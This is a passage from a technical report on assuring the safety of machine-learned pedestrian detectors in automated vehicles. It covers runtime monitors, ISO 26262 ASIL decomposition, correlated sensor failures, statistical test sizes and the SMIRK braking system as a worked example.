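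Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor scored 92.9%. It compares the detector's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. They trained it on images already labelled safe or unsafe, so unlike the other three monitors, it had learned what the detector's failures look like. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

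The 84.5% excludes everyone in the images the monitor rejected, who depend on what the car does after an alarm. Even in the accepted images, the detector missed nearly one person in six.

Results are worse on real driving data. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor is a small network that takes as input statistics of the detector's activations over four successive frames. It has to recognise frames in which the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The test included 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained such a miss.

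To catch 95% of the frames containing a miss, the monitor had to falsely flag 75.9% of the good frames. It would flag about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of those would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. At a threshold that caught half of the misses, it still flagged 24% of the good frames. These results support Yatbaz and colleagues' view that the monitor is a supervisory signal to combine with other evidence rather than a safety mechanism in its own right.

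They also tested the simplest idea, distrusting the detector when its confidence is low. This did worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain both more people to miss and more people the detector finds with high confidence.

### Rules for the detector's output

ISO 26262 lists ways to detect errors in software, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that these can generally work equally well for learned components. A range check on a pedestrian detector might reject a box that lies outside the image. A plausibility check might flag a pedestrian who moves ten metres between two frames.

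The Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, introduced, generates such checks automatically. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities must behave over time. An example is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

Here G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away. A tool turns the rule into code and pairs it with a plain-English version. This is excellent for traceability because an assessor can follow a safety goal to a rule, the rule to its code, and the code to a log of violations.

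Yang and Wang tested FAME on the detector YOLOv4 in the driving simulator CARLA. For any object within 30 metres that it classified as a pedestrian, the detector had to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

| Scenarios | Detector failures | Failures FAME flagged | False alarms |
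|---|---|---|---|
| 100 difficult | 31 | 29 (93.5%) | Not given |
| 100 ordinary | Detector 99% reliable | Not given | 0 |

In one of the failures the monitor flagged, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. This triggered the monitor because the pedestrian had disappeared from the detections without leaving the area. This design is best at catching detections that flicker or disappear.

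The 93.5% detection rate mostly confirms that the generated code evaluates the monitor's rule correctly, because Yang and Wang used the same rule to count failures. With only 31 failures, the true rate could be as low as 79%. For false alarms, Yang and Wang give an upper limit of 3.6% at 95% confidence, or about one in every 28 ordinary scenarios. A car that met a few dozen pedestrians an hour could brake needlessly every hour and still be within that limit. The number of false alarms in the 69 difficult runs that the detector handled correctly would be more informative.

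The two failures that FAME missed show the main weakness of output rules. In both, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. A simulator can supply the object's true class, but in a car the monitor would have to rely on the detector for it.

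### A second way to detect the person

The monitor needs its own information about the road to catch a pedestrian whom the camera network never detects. Conventional code can take the points that a lidar measures, remove those on the road surface and group the rest into objects. A person in dark clothing at dusk may be hard to see in a camera image but still stand out in the lidar data as a shape 1.7 metres tall. Radar also works in the dark and copes better with fog. It is less reliable for people crossing the road, because they barely move towards or away from the radar and can look like part of the stationary background.

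Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, conclude from the available performance data that a single channel based on neural networks can't achieve the failure rate required for its safety level in driverless freight trains. They therefore propose two channels, one of which uses conventional image processing without AI, and a statistical test of whether the two fail independently. When both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the train acts on the shorter distance.

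A separate collision-avoidance function brakes by itself when anything solid is in the car's path, instead of passing its detections to the driving software. It can therefore also catch errors that happen after detection, like the wrong path predictions in the Uber crash in Tempe.

The pedestrian was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. By a rough calculation, if such a function had used a simple check of the lane to trigger braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph instead of 39 mph. That might well have saved her life, but it would not have met a requirement to stop.

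### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Englund and colleagues hoped the cage would let them develop the network without an ASIL. ISO 26262 permits this through *ASIL decomposition*, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones that can each have a lower ASIL. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no other way to lower the ASIL of a learned component after the hazard analysis.

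Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets the conditions for decomposing a safety requirement into two. An ASIL D requirement may become C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management). Each new requirement must satisfy the original one by itself, and the elements that implement them must be sufficiently independent. If the elements are not, both requirements inherit the original ASIL. When one element performs the function and the other monitors it, the monitor should have the higher level. The current edition (2018) keeps the decomposition clause and adds guidance on dependent failures. ISO has listed that edition for revision since July 2024.

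Suppose the original requirement is that the car shall brake for any pedestrian in its path from at least 23 metres away, the stopping distance from 50 km/h calculated earlier. The engineers could split it as follows:

- **Camera channel:** the network and its tracker shall request braking for every pedestrian in the path from at least 23 metres.
- **Lidar channel:** conventional code shall request braking for every object in the path taller than 50 centimetres, also from at least 23 metres.

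| Split | Camera channel | Lidar channel | Consequence for the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + A | ASIL A | ASIL C | The network still needs evidence for ASIL A |
| B + B | ASIL B | ASIL B | The network still needs evidence for ASIL B |
| D + QM | QM | ASIL D | The trace can end at the lidar code |

Only the last split frees the network from having to meet an ASIL. The lidar code then has to meet the full requirement at ASIL D on its own. The network is still useful because it can recognise people earlier and let the car slow down smoothly, but the safety case no longer depends on it. The component that combines the two braking requests, here a single line of code that applies the brakes if either channel requests it, also stays at ASIL D because decomposition generally doesn't apply to elements that choose between channels.

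Each requirement must be sufficient by itself, which rules out the first two designs. A check for unfamiliar images can't stop the car for a pedestrian in a familiar scene, and a check on the network's output can't stop it for someone the network never reported. Englund and colleagues described their cage both as functionally redundant to the main system and as a detector of anomalies in its input, but an anomaly detector can't do the job of a redundant system.

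Yang and Wang's claim about FAME has the same problem. They suggest pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under ISO's rules, if the monitor is ASIL B, the network must still meet at least ASIL B, and the manufacturer would need a way to develop it to that level. FAME may be a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't satisfy the pedestrian requirement without the network.

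### Failures that the two channels share

The D + QM split looks safe because a pedestrian is in danger only if both channels fail. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. If each misses a pedestrian with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and both channels miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. A correlation of 0.01 makes a joint miss 11 times as likely. A correlation of 0.6 makes it 600 times as likely, and the second channel then catches only 40% of the pedestrians the first one misses.

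An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for two neural networks that do the same task. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small images and varied how much the networks had in common. Even with separate training data and different architectures, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.6, presumably because some images are hard to classify. Training the networks to disagree could reduce the average correlation to zero, but in preliminary experiments this made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively but did not remove it.

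These are toy datasets, and a camera and a lidar differ much more than two views of a digit. Still, a manufacturer has a strong incentive to assume independence without checking, because it would greatly reduce the testing required. If perception may cause one fatal accident in five billion kilometres, two independent subsystems would need about 28,700 times less test data than a single system, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula.

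BMW's safety framework for its first car that lets the driver look away from the road contains a smaller example of the same saving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, consider a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited sample, the estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is

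p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the combined system would take about 100 times as much data to support the same figure. But the three sensors' totals would be the same if the second and third sensors had missed the same pedestrian. The car would then have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate. Werling and colleagues say they assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. An assessor should ask for the list of encounters that each sensor missed, to check whether any coincide.

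Other shared causes lie outside the sensors. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends that redundant networks have different models, training data and development teams. Even then, if both teams buy labels from the same company and its labellers overlook people in wheelchairs, both networks may learn to overlook them too. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calibration faults can shift the data while every sensor still appears healthy. If the lidar points one degree to the side, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from their true position, possibly outside the path that the code checks.

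Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose redundancy inside a single large network. Camera and lidar data pass through separate branches into a shared internal representation, and they compare this separation to the independence that ISO 26262 requires. In their planned implementation, however, a program projects the lidar points onto the camera image, and a single network processes the combined result. A calibration error or a flaw in that network would affect both sensors. They leave verifying independence to future work, and until someone verifies it, both branches would have to keep the original ASIL.

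Engineers look for such causes in a dependent failure analysis. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) extends this analysis from malfunctions to the technological shortcomings of sensors. Pedestrian stopping needs this extension because dense fog weakens both camera and lidar without breaking either, so engineers who considered only broken parts would conclude that the two sensors are independent. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

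### Monitors that are themselves learned

The monitor that best detected missed people in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment is a neural network that depends on two others. A trace that ends there still ends in an opaque component, and the assessor has the same questions about its weights as about those of the perception network. The stored-activation check is little better, because an engineer can review the code that measures distances but not the activations it compares. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that new kinds of data may force the team to retrain the monitor as well as the main network, and to revise the safety case.

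It is more convincing to keep a learned monitor in the car but leave it out of the safety case than to justify it by its error rates. The monitor can still prevent some accidents as an extra layer of protection, while the safety case relies on a channel that someone can verify. Known error rates are a reasonable substitute for an explanation of the monitor, but the trace would then end at the test results, and if those are good enough for the monitor, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be good enough for the detector.

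### Monitors too simple to recognise a pedestrian

The opposite objection to the lidar check is that if twenty pages of conventional code could recognise pedestrians, the network would be unnecessary. The usual reply is that the monitor only has to detect a solid object in the car's path, because the car should stop for a fallen tree as well as a pedestrian.

This works for people who are already in the car's path, but not for those about to enter it. A car at 50 km/h would cover its 23-metre stopping distance in about 1.7 seconds without braking. In that time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.3 metres. To stop for everyone who walks into the road, the car has to start braking when they are 2.3 metres outside its path. A check covering a corridor that wide would also make the car brake for lamp posts, parked cars and people waiting on the pavement.

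The code could ignore objects that aren't moving towards the path, such as lamp posts, but it would then also ignore a child standing at the kerb who is about to run. Slowing to 30 km/h also helps, because it cuts the stopping distance to 10 metres and the extra margin to 1.7 metres. But the car still needs some judgement about what people are likely to do, and a simple monitor can't provide it.

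For driver assistance, engineers can rely on the driver to handle errors that the monitor doesn't catch. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a limiter that prevents violent steering. The limiter needs no complex perception and is simple enough to verify at ASIL D, and the driver can correct the gentler errors it lets through. They explain that this separation stops working once the driver is allowed to look away, because safety then depends mostly on the components that detect danger.

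A simple monitor can therefore cover part of the pedestrian requirement. The engineers could write one requirement for people already in the path at least 23 metres ahead and end its trace at the lidar code. They would need a second requirement for people about to step into the path, which only the network can meet. No redundant component covers this second requirement, so it stays at ASIL D, and its trace has to end somewhere other than the lidar code.

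### Braking on doubt or ignoring a doubtful detection

A monitor also needs a safe reaction to trigger, and in traffic there is often no obvious one. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard mostly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. But an automated car that switches off its perception at 50 km/h becomes more dangerous. The standard's decomposition rules cover this case by requiring developers to show that redundant elements will be available when needed.

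Suppose the camera network reports a pedestrian, but the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. Ignoring the detection avoids *phantom braking*, which is braking for something that isn't there, but it could leave a real pedestrian unprotected, such as someone in a carnival costume. Braking whenever the monitor flags an image makes that pedestrian safer but puts the drivers behind at greater risk.

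The SMIRK research system takes the first course and discards pedestrian detections that look unfamiliar. This is defensible in an emergency braking system for a car with an attentive driver, who is still responsible for stopping. The driverless car in the running example has nobody else to brake, so discarding the detection would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

The same choice arises when channels disagree. The following figures assume that each channel misses one of every 1,000 pedestrians, reports a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and fails independently of the others.

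| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrians | Phantom braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels detects a person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two channels detect a person | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three channels detect a person | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting is the best compromise, which is why Werling and colleagues use it in their example. But it needs a third channel that fails independently of the other two. It also undermines the D + QM split above, because the lidar code could no longer stop the car by itself.

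The reaction can also be milder than an emergency stop. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping in a controlled way, switching to a backup system, and continuing with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed and with more distance to the car ahead. The last option is important because of false alarms. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that rejects 5% of good frames raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Passengers would not accept a car that brakes hard each time, but the car could slow from 50 to 30 km/h when alarms persist, which cuts its stopping distance by more than half. With Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor set to catch 95% of the misses, the car would drive slowly almost all the time.

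Missed pedestrians and phantom braking belong to different safety goals, and ISO requires engineers to decompose each safety requirement individually. The monitor, like the detector, therefore needs a separate limit on each type of error. If only one limit is recorded, an engineer can adjust the alarm threshold to meet it and make the other hazard worse without violating any requirement.

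## Tracing to test results

A simple monitor can't meet the requirement to stop for people who are about to step into the car's path, so the trace for that requirement still needs an endpoint. The remaining candidate is the network's measured behaviour. Testers run the network in situations its developers did not use, count its errors and record the counts in a verification report, where the trace ends. Since nobody can review the weights as they would review code, the case that a network is safe depends almost entirely on how many tests it passed and how well those tests represent real driving.

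### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of tests

According to Hawkins, developers must test each AI component that can run by itself, and then the integrated AI system. The test cases must adequately verify the AI safety requirements within the specified input space. Developers derive these cases using the methods that ISO 26262 lists for conventional code, such as the input classes and boundary values in the brake-function tests, and also by guessing likely errors from experience.

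Each test case needs a pass/fail criterion. A single image rarely works as a test case for a network, because a requirement on recall allows some misses. A better test case would be 1,000 approaches to pedestrians at dusk, which the detector passes if it reports at most two of the pedestrians too late for the car to stop. The team has to set this limit before it sees the results, or it could choose one that the detector already meets.

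Developers must also provide evidence that the system has no unintended functionality. Testers can check for a suspected wrong cue with pairs of images, such as the same pedestrian with and without zebra stripes. If the detector finds 990 of 1,000 people with the stripes but only 930 of them without, it depends on the stripes. Such pairs reveal only the cues somebody thought to test. A random sample of real encounters shows less about why the detector misses people, but it can include misses nobody predicted. Traces to data and to the inside of the network don't reveal such misses, which is probably the best argument for ending a trace at test results.

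Finally, developers must validate that the car meets the allocated requirements with the AI system installed. The trace therefore ends in two reports, a verification report on ML safety requirements such as recall and a validation report on the requirement to stop. A detector that finds every pedestrian, but too late for the car to stop, could pass a recall test and still fail validation.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much testing is enough. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) calls this a gap in method, because the document states what developers must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

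### Thirty thousand encounters without a failure

Let p be the probability that the car fails in one encounter with a pedestrian. The probability of seeing no failure in n independent encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a system has probability p of failing in each encounter, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent encounters falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n encounters without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug trial.

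ISO 21448 contains the same calculation in an example about emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the required test distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is the permitted chance of passing a system with a higher rate. For α = 0.05, the required distance is 3.0/A.

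| Requirement | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 10⁻² per encounter | 300 encounters |
| At most 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 30,000 encounters |
| At most 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |

The last row is the vehicle-level limit from the lane-keeping example. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years to demonstrate it.

Betschinske and colleagues describe a shortcut that ISO 21448 has adopted. The failure rate per hour equals the rate at which a dangerous situation arises multiplied by the probability of failing in it. Suppose someone runs out in front of the car once every 10,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour then allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and 30,000 staged encounters can replace 300 million hours of driving.

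The team also has to estimate how often people run out, and the chances of error in the two estimates add up. For 95% confidence overall, the team could make each estimate with 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of encounters needed to about 37,000. The shortcut doesn't help with common situations. If people cross in front of the car ten times an hour, the limit per encounter is 10⁻⁹, and the team needs three billion encounters.

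Staged encounters must also resemble real ones. Werling and colleagues describe re-enacting a rare hazard 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn at random from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars. If the track team chose the speeds itself, it might unconsciously avoid the difficult ones.

Redundant sensors can also reduce testing, but only if their errors are almost uncorrelated. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even for weakly correlated subsystems, a manufacturer would need at least 15 billion test frames. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none could fully replace it.

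Verification reports should also label each number as an estimate or an upper bound. Werling and colleagues consider a lane-keeping function that drives for 2,000 hours without a failure. Their formula adds one to the number of observed failures, giving an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The 95% upper bound from the same data is three times as high. An assessor who mistook the estimate for a bound would accept the system on much weaker evidence than intended.

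### Twenty frames of the same person

The rule of three requires independent trials, and successive video frames are not independent, as the derivation of requirements already showed. Suppose a detector makes no errors in 30,000 frames, which show 1,500 people for two seconds each at 10 frames per second. Applying the rule to the frames gives a miss rate below 10⁻⁴. Statisticians correct for repeated measurements with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

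n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same person.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 2,400 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.0020 |

If all 30,000 frames showed one person and ρ were 0.6, the effective sample size would be 1.7.

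The formula is exact only for the uncertainty of an average, so it gives a rough guide when failures are rare. If the detector missed nobody, the testers also have no errors from which to estimate ρ. The cautious solution is to count each person once, as a pass or a fail, which also matches a requirement on whole encounters. Even then, 1,500 people filmed on one street on one evening share the same light and camera calibration, so the report should list the places and days of recording as well as the number of people.

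### What happens after a miss

A large test of a real detector will usually include some failures. The team can allow for them by choosing a number k in advance and making the test long enough that a detector at the permitted limit would have at most k failures only 5% of the time. If λ is the number of failures expected at that limit, the condition is

Σ e^(−λ)·λⁱ / i! ≤ 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

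For a limit of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, this gives the following test lengths. The last column is the chance that a good detector, one that fails a fifth as often as the limit allows, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 98% |

The shortest test is therefore a poor choice, because it rejects the good detector almost half the time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) instead chooses sample sizes that give a sufficiently good system at least an 80% chance of passing. It describes these sizes as practically manageable, but its limit is one failure in 1,000, which is ten times looser than the limit here.

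Betschinske and colleagues point out that the team can't start with the shortest test and extend it after a failure. Suppose it plans a test that requires 30,000 encounters without a failure, sees one, and continues to 47,400, hoping to see no more. A detector exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, so its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

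Depending on how serious the failure is, engineers may have to change the system and start a new test. If they retrain the network on the person it missed, they also need new verification data, because the old data has now influenced development.

### Children at night

A *slice* is a part of the test data that shares a condition, such as children, night or partly hidden pedestrians. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the slices. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write it as

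θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

where θᵢ is the failure probability in one class of scenario and Opᵢ is how often that class occurs in operation. The following figures are invented. They assume a requirement that the detector may report a pedestrian too late in at most 2% of encounters.

| Slice | Share of encounters | Late or missing reports | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day, fully visible | 85% | 0.5% | 0.43% |
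| Adults at night | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Adults by day, partly hidden | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Children by day | 2.5% | 4% | 0.10% |
| Children at night | 0.5% | 40% | 0.20% |
| All | 100% | | 1.2% |

The detector passes comfortably, although it reports four in ten children at night too late. Each slice therefore needs its own criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a module that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The module's accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry conditions. This is a sensible check for neglected areas but a weak safety limit, because by itself it would allow 99% accuracy in towns and 97% in the country, where errors would be three times as common. A limit on the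 failure rate in each slice would be stronger.

Testing each slice separately requires more data. A random sample of 30,000 encounters includes only about 150 with children at night, and even with no failures among those, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2%. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁴ in each of 20 slices would take 600,000 encounters.

Teams therefore collect extra data on rare and difficult cases, as Hawkins's team does for fog and low light. Because these cases are overrepresented, a simple average over the dataset doesn't give the failure rate in traffic. To estimate that rate, testers have to weight the result for each slice of the data by its share of real traffic, and an assessor should be able to trace those shares to traffic data.

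Testing one condition at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements of the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. The other vehicle's angle had no significant effect in 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time, but it had a significant effect in 96 experiments that covered all 16 combinations of four factors. The first set missed the effect because it varied the angle only at low speed, and in the formula that generated the data, the angle matters only at high speed. Similarly, a detector might find children as reliably as adults by day but less reliably at night.

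### Simulated haze and real fog

Testers can't produce fog on demand, so they often simulate it. In Hawkins's road-sign example, testers added more and more artificial haze to images until the model no longer met its requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They used DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification. The selected model, 3b, met the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

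Hawkins says the team must show that the model is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze test doesn't show this because it compares the model with the 0.90 threshold, not with drivers. It also has the weaknesses of mean average precision, so a model could pass at a haze level of 0.5 and still miss the most distant signs.

It is also unclear how much fog a level of 0.5 represents. Suppose it means that grey replaces half of every pixel's value. Near and distant objects then lose the same share of their contrast, but in real fog, contrast falls with distance. A standard approximation for the share that remains is

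contrast remaining = e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. When visibility is 100 metres, a sign 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a sign 80 metres away keeps 9%. The distant sign would keep half of its contrast only if visibility were about 350 metres. For the signs that the car most needs to detect early, a haze level of 0.5 may therefore correspond to fairly light fog.

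Real fog also scatters light from the car's headlights back into the camera and leaves droplets on the lens. The haze test is useful for comparing candidate models and rejecting fragile ones, but a pass is weak evidence that a model can handle a particular density of fog until someone compares the simulated images with real ones taken at a measured visibility.

This matters for the trace because Hawkins suggests the team could respond to the results by letting the system operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to recognise that level while driving. It could estimate visibility in metres, but a haze level of 0.5 is a setting in an image-processing program.

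### From images to a moving car

Testers can run a detector on recorded images overnight and repeat the test for every new version. Testing the whole car takes longer, but it shows whether the car stops. In 2018, Borg and colleagues recommended both simulated tests of the whole system and the safety cage.

Results on images can be a poor guide to what the car will do. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of a car following another vehicle, with artificial errors in what the car perceived. Collisions became rarer as the share of time in which the car detected the vehicle ahead rose to about 75%, but no rarer above that. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

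So a detector with a recall of 0.95 might not make the car any safer than one with 0.80, and two detectors with the same recall might differ greatly in safety. If one misses every tenth frame and the other misses ten frames in a row, both have a recall of 0.90 over 100 frames. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a car with the second detector travels 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian. The 75% threshold comes from one simulated system, and other cars will have different thresholds. But the result is a good reason to test detectors on video and set a limit on the longest run of missed frames.

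The results of image tests and vehicle tests can disagree in either direction. The Uber car in Tempe might have passed a test of obstacle detection alone. A car may also stop in a vehicle test because the lidar channel detected a pedestrian that the network missed. If the testers record only that the car stopped, they credit the network with a detection it didn't make. They need to record each channel's output in every vehicle test.

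Teams also have to choose the scenarios. Zhao and colleagues compared scenario-based testing, in which testers select situations, with random driving, in which situations arise by chance, and found that neither is always better. Suppose all failures occur in one of 100 scenario classes, and testers divide their tests equally among the classes. If that class makes up 0.01% of real encounters, they test it 100 times as often as random driving would. If it makes up 20%, random driving tests it 20 times as often. Teams therefore need selected scenarios to find rare dangers and random driving to estimate the overall risk.

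A simulator adds another uncertainty, because near misses may be more or less frequent in simulation than on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

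The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. This narrow range describes only the simulator. The rate measured on the road is 3.4%, which lies outside the range, and its uncertainty runs from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Running more simulated scenarios cannot reduce that uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test does not prove that a simulator is faithful, particularly when failures are so rare that a small road sample contains none. A requirement of 10⁻⁴ per encounter concerns failures this rare, so the team also needs evidence that the simulator's physics and sensor models are right.

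### Networks without a pedestrian output

*End-to-end* driving networks, like the planners discussed earlier, may not produce a list of detected pedestrians, so a requirement such as "recall of at least 0.95" cannot be applied to them. In that case, the trace links the stopping requirement directly to tests of the path or of the whole car.

This makes the evidence more direct but more expensive. The team needs the same 30,000 encounters, but recorded video is less useful. Werling and colleagues can feed recorded sensor data through each new version of a perception component because a detector doesn't influence what the camera sees. A driving network does influence it, so if a new version brakes earlier, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would no longer occur. The team has to repeat the encounters on a track or rely on a simulator. Failures are also harder to diagnose, because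 engineers can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or represented them internally but planned a bad path.

Work published in 2026 suggests how teams might still test such networks on recordings. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA altered driving clips, and Gagvani and colleagues added pedestrians to real scenes. A team could turn these clips and scenes into requirement-based tests by adding a criterion, for example that the planned path must stop short of any pedestrian in it. A change in the path is not enough to count as a failure, since engineers want the car to slow down in fog. Passing on single planned paths would also not show that the car stops at the end of a whole approach.

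Developers can also add an output that reports pedestrians and test it like an ordinary detector, with the usual requirement on recall. But the planned path may not depend on that output, so the network could report a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them. Testers would need to check how often that happens. Explanations in words have the same weakness, because a network can generate text saying the car is slowing for a pedestrian when something else determines its speed.

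An output that the planner uses in its decision is better evidence. GTRS, for example, chooses among scored candidate paths. For a planner like this, a team could require a collision score below a fixed limit for every path that would hit a pedestrian. The team could test this on recordings, because the requirement concerns the scores for one moment and not what the car does next. The team would also need conventional code to reject any path whose collision score is below the limit, since a good progress score might otherwise outweigh a bad collision score.

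The lidar check from the previous section works with an end-to-end network too, because it needs only the planned path and the lidar data. It can stop the car for a person already in the path. The team still has to show that the car slows down in time for the child at the kerb, in enough independent encounters by day and at night.

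## One complete trace: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is an automatic braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. Its developers published its requirements, data, monitor and test results, so anyone can trace one requirement from start to finish in a single system, whereas the evidence so far has come from many. RISE built SMIRK with Semcon, QRTech, Infotiv and Combitech in SMILE III, a successor to the project in which Englund and colleagues planned their safety cage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the safety case, which follows the AMLAS method and consists of 34 artefacts, from the system requirements to a log of known errors.

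The team deliberately kept the operational design domain small. SMIRK works on single-lane country roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. RISE warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning adds, and RISE assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

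In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system to other researchers who study requirements, testing and verification. Its detector is several years old and newer ones perform better, but that makes little difference to how a team links a requirement to evidence.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar detects an object, and conventional code calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, the code sends the latest camera image to the detector, a YOLOv5s network with about 7.5 million weights.
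3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network, called an *autoencoder*, checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data.
4. A few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes with full force.

The autoencoder, the main part of the monitor, compresses the picture of the detected figure into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. Because the team trained it on the development images, it should reconstruct similar figures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the mean squared error of the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK classifies the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake for it. SMIRK keeps that classification even if later images of the same object look normal.

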